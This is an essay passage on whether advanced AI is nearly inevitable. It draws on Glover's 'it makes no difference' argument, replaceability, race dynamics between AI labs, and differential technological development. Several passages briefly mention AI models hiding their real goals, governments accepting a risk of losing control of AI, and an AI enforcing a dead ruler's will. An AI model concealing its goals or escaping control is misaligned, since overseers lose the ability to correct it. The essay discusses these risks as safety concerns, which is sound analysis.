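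There seem to be more ways to reach advanced AI than to make porcelain, though most of them are untested. Engineers might copy the brain in detail or simulate evolution, but both look far harder than training neural networks. There is also more than one way to build those networks. In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced a design called Mamba, which did at least as well on language as transformers of the same size. This makes the transformer look less like a lucky invention that nothing could replace. But they tested Mamba only on fairly small models, so the result doesn't prove that AI would have advanced as quickly without the transformer.

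A government can suppress a science within its own country for a long time. In 1948 the Soviet government outlawed mainstream genetics in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, and the subject recovered there only after 1964. Biologists elsewhere carried on, and James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. A national ban on advanced AI would probably not stop work on it in other countries either.

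A worldwide ban, by contrast, would also affect some of the other conditions. Fewer people would be searching, and those who continued in secret would find it harder to buy chips and compare results. But people would still have their existing knowledge about building AI, and the reward for breaking the ban would be as large as before.

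## What near-inevitability implies for action

An engineer who thinks advanced AI is coming whatever she does may conclude that it makes no difference whether she helps to build it. People made the same argument about weapons long before they applied it to AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses.

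The argument is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as Glover does. If the outcome is the same either way, it is unclear what the scientist has done wrong. But the same excuse would cover a contract killer, since the client can usually find someone else to do the job.

### Small differences

Glover first deals with the claim that one person's act makes only a small difference. Often the difference seems small only because the problem is so large. A donation won't end a famine, but it may save someone's life, and that life matters no less because many others are starving.

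Another mistake is to treat a harm that nobody would notice as no harm. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return, and this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has hurt nobody, yet all the lunches are gone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch, as in the first raid. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

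Elections work differently, because a vote has no direct effect on who wins unless it makes or breaks a tie. Glover calls this an absolute threshold. If you know your candidate will win by thousands, you need some other reason to vote.

The date when advanced AI arrives seems to depend on many small contributions that add up. Suppose 10,000 researchers together bring it forward by five years. Each one's share is about four hours, and around 30,000 people die worldwide in that time. If advanced AI would cure most diseases, even one researcher's share matters a lot. If the world needs that time to prepare for something dangerous, the same share does harm.

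Political efforts are more like elections. If a company will change a policy only once 300 of its staff have signed a letter, the 400th signature has no direct effect. But people rarely know the count in advance. A signature with a 1 in 500 chance of being decisive is worth, on average, 1/500 of whatever the letter achieves.

### What happens when someone refuses

The scientist's claim is stronger, because he says his choice makes no difference at all. A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thinks this reply fails. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that the question has to describe the situation fully, so it becomes "What if every scientist took such a job whenever someone equally good would otherwise take it?" The answer is still that it would make no difference.

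Glover prefers to look at side effects. The scientist could do useful research instead, which his replacement might never have done. If he refuses on principle, his colleagues may think a little worse of weapons work, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Glover accepts that side effects won't always justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might still do better to take the job.

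The claim that a replacement would do the same work also needs checking. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the replacement leaves another job, which someone else then fills, and so on. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI company, her replacement might leave a hospital or a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, and the full effect of her decision includes every step in this chain.

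The careers charity 80,000 Hours later decided it had overstated the idea of replaceability, which it had helped to popularise. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that anyone who wants to be confident that they have little impact because they are replaceable needs a much more detailed analysis. It adds that people who fit a job well are probably not very replaceable. So the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest for the people with the most influence on AI. A company can easily replace a junior programmer, but a researcher may find an important method two years before anyone else would have.

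Replaceability can also be a reason to accept a job. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, who becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so that she can give away much of her salary. If she had turned down the job, someone else would have taken it and caused at least as much pollution. MacAskill argues that the people worst affected by climate change would want her to take the job if they understood this. He also gives the real example of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less productive than they would have been under another manager, and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews.

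MacAskill doesn't defend jobs like contract killing, and he accepts that people in controversial jobs may burn out or absorb their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly, so that abandoning the plans would be embarrassing.

A useful test for AI, too, is to ask what the affected people would want if they were well informed. They might well want a careful person to take a safety job at a company that will exist anyway. They would have less reason to want a brilliant engineer to speed up the development of a dangerous system, however careful she is.

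### Refusing to take part

Some people would refuse the weapons job even if they were sure refusing would change nothing. Glover names this attitude after the Soviet writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. On this view, we are responsible for our own acts in a way that we are not for what others do.

Glover tests the idea on a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and offer to free nineteen of them if a visitor shoots the other one. Glover thinks a visitor who refuses is putting his own innocence above nineteen lives. We may admire someone who can't bring himself to shoot, but in Glover's view that doesn't make his decision right.

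An engineer at an AI company has a weaker case for taking part than Williams's visitor does. The visitor knows exactly what will happen if he refuses, while the engineer has to predict what her company's rivals will do, how careful her own company will remain, and how the system will behave. Her salary also gives her an incentive to believe the convenient answer. So she should be suspicious of "someone else will do it" even if she cares only about consequences.

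Fairness may be another reason to hold back. Suppose every leading company agreed to pause, and one secretly carried on because its small project could not affect the outcome. Glover thinks unfairness matters when it makes others worse off, as when one person stops pushing a car and everyone else has to push harder. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, replies that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong to benefit from other people's efforts without contributing, even if nobody has to work harder.

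### Whether careful developers should go first

Companies also use this reasoning. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it is developing a technology that it thinks may be one of the most dangerous in history. It calls this "a calculated bet", arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who focus on safety should be among the leaders.

Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by joining the race to build advanced AI depends partly on how much its entry makes everyone hurry. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the risk is 10% if a careful company finishes first and 30% if a careless one does. If a careful company joins a race between careless ones and has a 25% chance of winning, the risk falls from 30% to 25% (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 30%). But if the extra hurry adds five points to the risk whoever wins, the total is back to 30% and the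 careful company has achieved nothing. If the hurry adds more than five points, the company has made things worse.

Competition probably makes AI developers hurry somewhat more. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of competing AI teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes their result as showing that developers have less incentive to be safe when arriving first is valuable. It also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed, even if the total amount stays the same. A careful company that enters the race adds one more competitor, so this finding applies directly to it.

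*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to developers who are behind as the most likely to cut corners. If real companies behave as its title suggests, a careful company that takes the lead may make the others less careful. But the experiment used a simplified race, and real companies also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

Governments may behave the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. It warns that officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind.

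Competition can sometimes improve safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and demand for reliable products can change the result. A leading company can also show that a safety measure is affordable, which makes it harder for others to refuse it. In the example above, if the careful company's influence cut the careless companies' risk from 30% to 25% and nobody hurried, the total risk would fall to about 21%.

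The bet also requires the careful company to remain careful. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, partly because of its competitors. If pressure from rivals raised the careful company's risk from 10% to 20%, its entry would reduce the total risk by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, and a smaller increase in haste would cancel the benefit.

Physicists made a similar bet during the Second World War. Many who worked on the American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. The German programme never came close. When this became clear in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Soviet spies among them passed on designs that helped the Soviet Union test its own bomb in 1949. The original fear was reasonable given what the physicists knew, but the project continued after the reason for it had gone, and it helped another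 rival catch up.

The case for careful developers going first is reasonable but fragile. It is strongest for a company that joins a race already at full speed, follows the leaders without overtaking them, and pushes for rules that would bind it too. A company that sets new records for capability takes a much bigger gamble, because it may make others hurry.

### Preventing advanced AI or improving it

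If the arrival of advanced intelligence is nearly inevitable, trying to prevent it is worth much less, but trying to make it go well is worth almost as much as it would be otherwise. The figures here are illustrative, not estimates.

Suppose advanced AI has at least a 98% chance of eventually arriving under any realistic policy, and a 60% chance of a good outcome if it arrives. Prevention could then lower the chance of arrival by at most 2 points, from 100% to 98%. Since 40% of arrivals would go badly, this would lower the chance of a bad outcome by at most 0.8 points (0.02 × 0.4).

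Suppose AI has a 98% chance of arriving, and that safety research and good regulation could raise the chance of a good outcome, if it arrives, from 60% to 70%. They would then reduce the chance of a bad outcome by 0.98 × 0.1, or 9.8 percentage points. If arrival were certain, the reduction would be 10 points, so the small chance that AI never arrives hardly changes the result.

| Effort | What it changes | Fall in the chance of a bad outcome |
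| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevention, if arrival is nearly inevitable | Chance of arrival: 100% → 98% | 0.8 points |
| Prevention, if people really can stop it | Chance of arrival: 98% → 50% | 19.2 points |
| Improving how it goes | Chance of a good outcome, given arrival: 60% → 70% | 9.8 points |
| Ten-year delay, if each year adds 1 point | Chance of a good outcome, given arrival: 60% → 70% | 9.8 points |

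The second row shows how much the value of prevention depends on the claim of inevitability. Someone who is 80% sure that arrival is nearly inevitable, and thinks that if it isn't, prevention could cut the chance to 50%, should expect prevention to be worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 19.2, or about 4.5 points, nearly half as much as improving the outcome. Someone who is about 50% sure should value the two about equally. The evidence from repeated inventions and past bans doesn't seem strong enough to justify being 98% sure, so it would be a mistake to ignore prevention completely.

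The table also leaves out what each effort costs and how likely it is to succeed. It counts a world without advanced AI as a success, which overstates the case for prevention, because such a world would miss any cures and wealth that AI would have brought.

The last row matters most for policy. Near-inevitability concerns whether something ever happens, not when, so a ban that lasted only ten years could still be a success if people used those years to prepare. Someone can therefore support a treaty while believing it won't last. In the example, a ten-year delay is worth as much as the whole programme of research and regulation.

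The value of a delay depends mainly on who stops and what people do with the time. If only the careful companies stopped, careless ones might build advanced AI a few months later, and the chance of a good outcome could fall from 60% to 55%. The chance of a bad outcome would rise by 4.9 points. During a long delay, the world would also be exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced, and people would die from diseases that it might have cured.

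### What stays open when arrival does not

Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, people could still affect when it does, which other technologies exist by then, how it works, what values it has, who controls it and how many people can use it. They can't give all of these equal attention, and *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to compare them.

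They break the long-term effect of an event into three factors. Significance is how much value some state of affairs adds per year. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event. If T is how long the state of affairs lasts, and the event adds ΔT to its length and ΔV to its total value, then:

ΔV = (ΔV/ΔT) × T × (ΔT/T)

The three factors on the right are significance, persistence and contingency. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, a state of affairs would be worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have existed in the second and third periods anyway, and the event makes it exist in the first and fourth too. Its persistence is four periods, and its contingency is 0.5 because half of that time depends on the event. Its significance is 4.5, the average value of the two extra periods. Multiplying 4.5 ×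 4 × 0.5 gives 9, the total value of those two periods.

If the state of affairs is harmful, its significance is negative. When the effects are uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues calculate each factor from the expected values of V and T.

Under this framework, the arrival of AI can be enormously important and still be a poor target for action. Suppose advanced AI will exist for a million years, and someone's work makes it arrive 20 years sooner. The contingency is 20 divided by a million, or 0.002%. Now suppose a decision lets a small group keep control of AI for 1,000 years, when it would otherwise have lost control after 100. The contingency is 90%. If a year of AI existing mattered as much as a year of the group's control, the decision would have 45 times the effect of the work, because it changes 900 years instead of 20.

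This calculation treats each feature separately, which is a weakness. The date of arrival matters little in itself over a million years, but it could affect who is in control and how well prepared they are. The rough judgements below take such links into account.

| What could change | How long the effect might last | How easily it could go otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date | Short, unless it changes how well prepared people are | Fairly easily, by years |
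| Order of technologies | Short, unless it prevents a permanent disaster | Sometimes |
| Technical design | Decades, perhaps longer | Only where the alternatives work about as well |
| Values of the AI | Possibly very long | Fairly easily, early on |
| Who controls it | Possibly very long | Fairly easily, early on |
| How widely people can use it | Long once someone publishes a model | Easily before that |

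Values and control look like the best targets for action, because they could last a very long time and different people would choose differently. Anthropic explains its bet in the same document that describes how it wants its models to behave. Another company could write a quite different document and train an equally capable model on it. If AI systems later help design their successors, these early choices might last.

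Control could last for a similar reason. Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies. Franco ruled Spain for nearly 40 years until he died in 1975, and by the end of 1978 the country had a democratic constitution. If an AI faithfully carried out a dead ruler's wishes and had enough power to enforce them, the ruler's death would no longer limit how long that control lasted.

Features that last are often hard to change, however, because the same pressures that keep them in place would have produced them anyway. For example, competition will probably make AI useful to companies and armies, whatever its first developers want. The best opportunities are features that tend to last once people choose them but that competition doesn't determine. Which side of the road to drive on is a trivial example. Britain has driven on the left for centuries and France drives on the right, and neither gains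 an advantage from its side.

The end of slavery may be a more important case. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition was not bound to happen and depended heavily on a particular moral campaign. Others think industrial economies would have abandoned slavery anyway. If MacAskill is right, people can sometimes change very important outcomes even when powerful economic interests are affected. A comparable choice for AI might be whether models refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A company would lose very few customers by training its models to refuse.

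### Getting protection in place first

The order in which technologies arrive may not be fixed, even when all of them are coming. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive first. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe's main example is the seatbelt. The idea of holding passengers in place in a fast vehicle didn't depend on having an engine, so people could have invented seatbelts before cars, but instead it took decades. Other examples would be a vaccine that is ready before a disease spreads, or a safer substitute, such as solar power that became cheap before countries had built so many coal plants.

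The risk from a dangerous technology depends on how long it exists before the protection against it arrives. Suppose the technology arrives in 2035 and the protection in 2040, with a 2% chance of disaster in each unprotected year. The total risk is about 10%. If the protection arrives two years sooner, the risk falls to about 6%. Delaying the technology by two years would have the same effect, but speeding up both by two years would leave the risk unchanged.

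Having a protective technology is not always enough. The United States required seatbelts in new cars from 1968, but only about 14% of people wore them in the early 1980s, before states began to require people to wear them. An AI company could likewise have a good safety method and not use it because it made the product slower or more expensive.

Dafoe supports differential development and thinks it is the basis of the whole field of AI safety, but he has doubts about how often it can work. It requires finding two technically workable paths and predicting which would turn out better. Finding the paths is hard because anyone who can tell which technology will work next could make a fortune, so investors are already looking. Predicting the better one requires foreseeing which further inventions each path would lead to and how people would use them.

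Safety researchers can also end up doing work that companies would have paid for anyway. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers people prefer. It made chatbots much more useful, so companies had a strong reason to develop it themselves. Dafoe suggests that without the safety researchers it might have arrived about two years later. The method may have sped up the AI race by making AI easier to sell.

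He advises finding safety work that companies would not do in time. One candidate is detecting models that hide their real goals. Today's customers may not pay much for this, because the problem might become serious only when models are much more capable. By then there could be little time to solve it.

This fits Dafoe's general view that society sometimes resists attempts to change it. The Second World War devastated the economies of Germany and Japan, but within about a decade they had returned to their earlier growth paths. Similarly, if one company gives up a profitable product, another will probably sell it. Dafoe would rather people work on changes that don't meet this resistance and will last. He also recommends thinking hard before making large investments, because they are difficult to reverse. For example, American cities that spread out to suit cars are now hard to adapt to anything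 else.

People can also try to change the competitive pressure that discourages caution. If a law makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause, a company loses less by being careful. Changing this pressure may be harder than working around it, but it could have a much larger effect because it changes every company's incentives at once.

### Whether believing it makes it true

Dafoe discusses the worry that talking about AI as inevitable makes the public feel it has no other choice. He answers that reformers do better with an accurate picture of what they can change. That is right if the picture is accurate, but people's beliefs about AI partly determine what happens, so telling them what they can change may affect what they can change.

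Suppose two countries must each choose to race or pause. If both pause, each gets a result worth 10. A country that races gets 4 whatever the other does, and one that pauses while the other races gets 0. Pausing is then better for a country that thinks the other is more than 40% likely to pause. If both put that chance at 30%, both race, and each feels that events have proved it right. If both put it at 50%, both pause, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same.

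Beliefs matter less if a country gains a lot by racing alone. If racing while the other pauses were worth 12 instead of 4, racing would be better whatever either country believed. The countries would need inspections or penalties to make cheating on a pause less attractive.

It is unclear which of these situations AI companies and governments are in. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever when the risk is low, but they don't when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to agree on a slower pace. So evidence of serious danger and ways for rivals to check on each other might turn an apparently unavoidable race into one the participants could stop.

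Glover describes how such expectations can spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence and sell it too. A small party that wins a few more votes looks less hopeless, so more people vote for it next time. Public refusals to build dangerous AI could work the same way, and so could public statements that nobody can stop it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites researchers who warn that describing AI development as a race may undermine cooperation.

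This gives people a reason to state a forecast carefully, but not to hide it. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is 95% likely could give one probability under current policies and another if the leading countries signed a treaty with inspections. If the second number is much lower, people will know a treaty is worth attempting. If advanced AI is still 95% likely with a treaty, they will know to put their effort into making its arrival go well.
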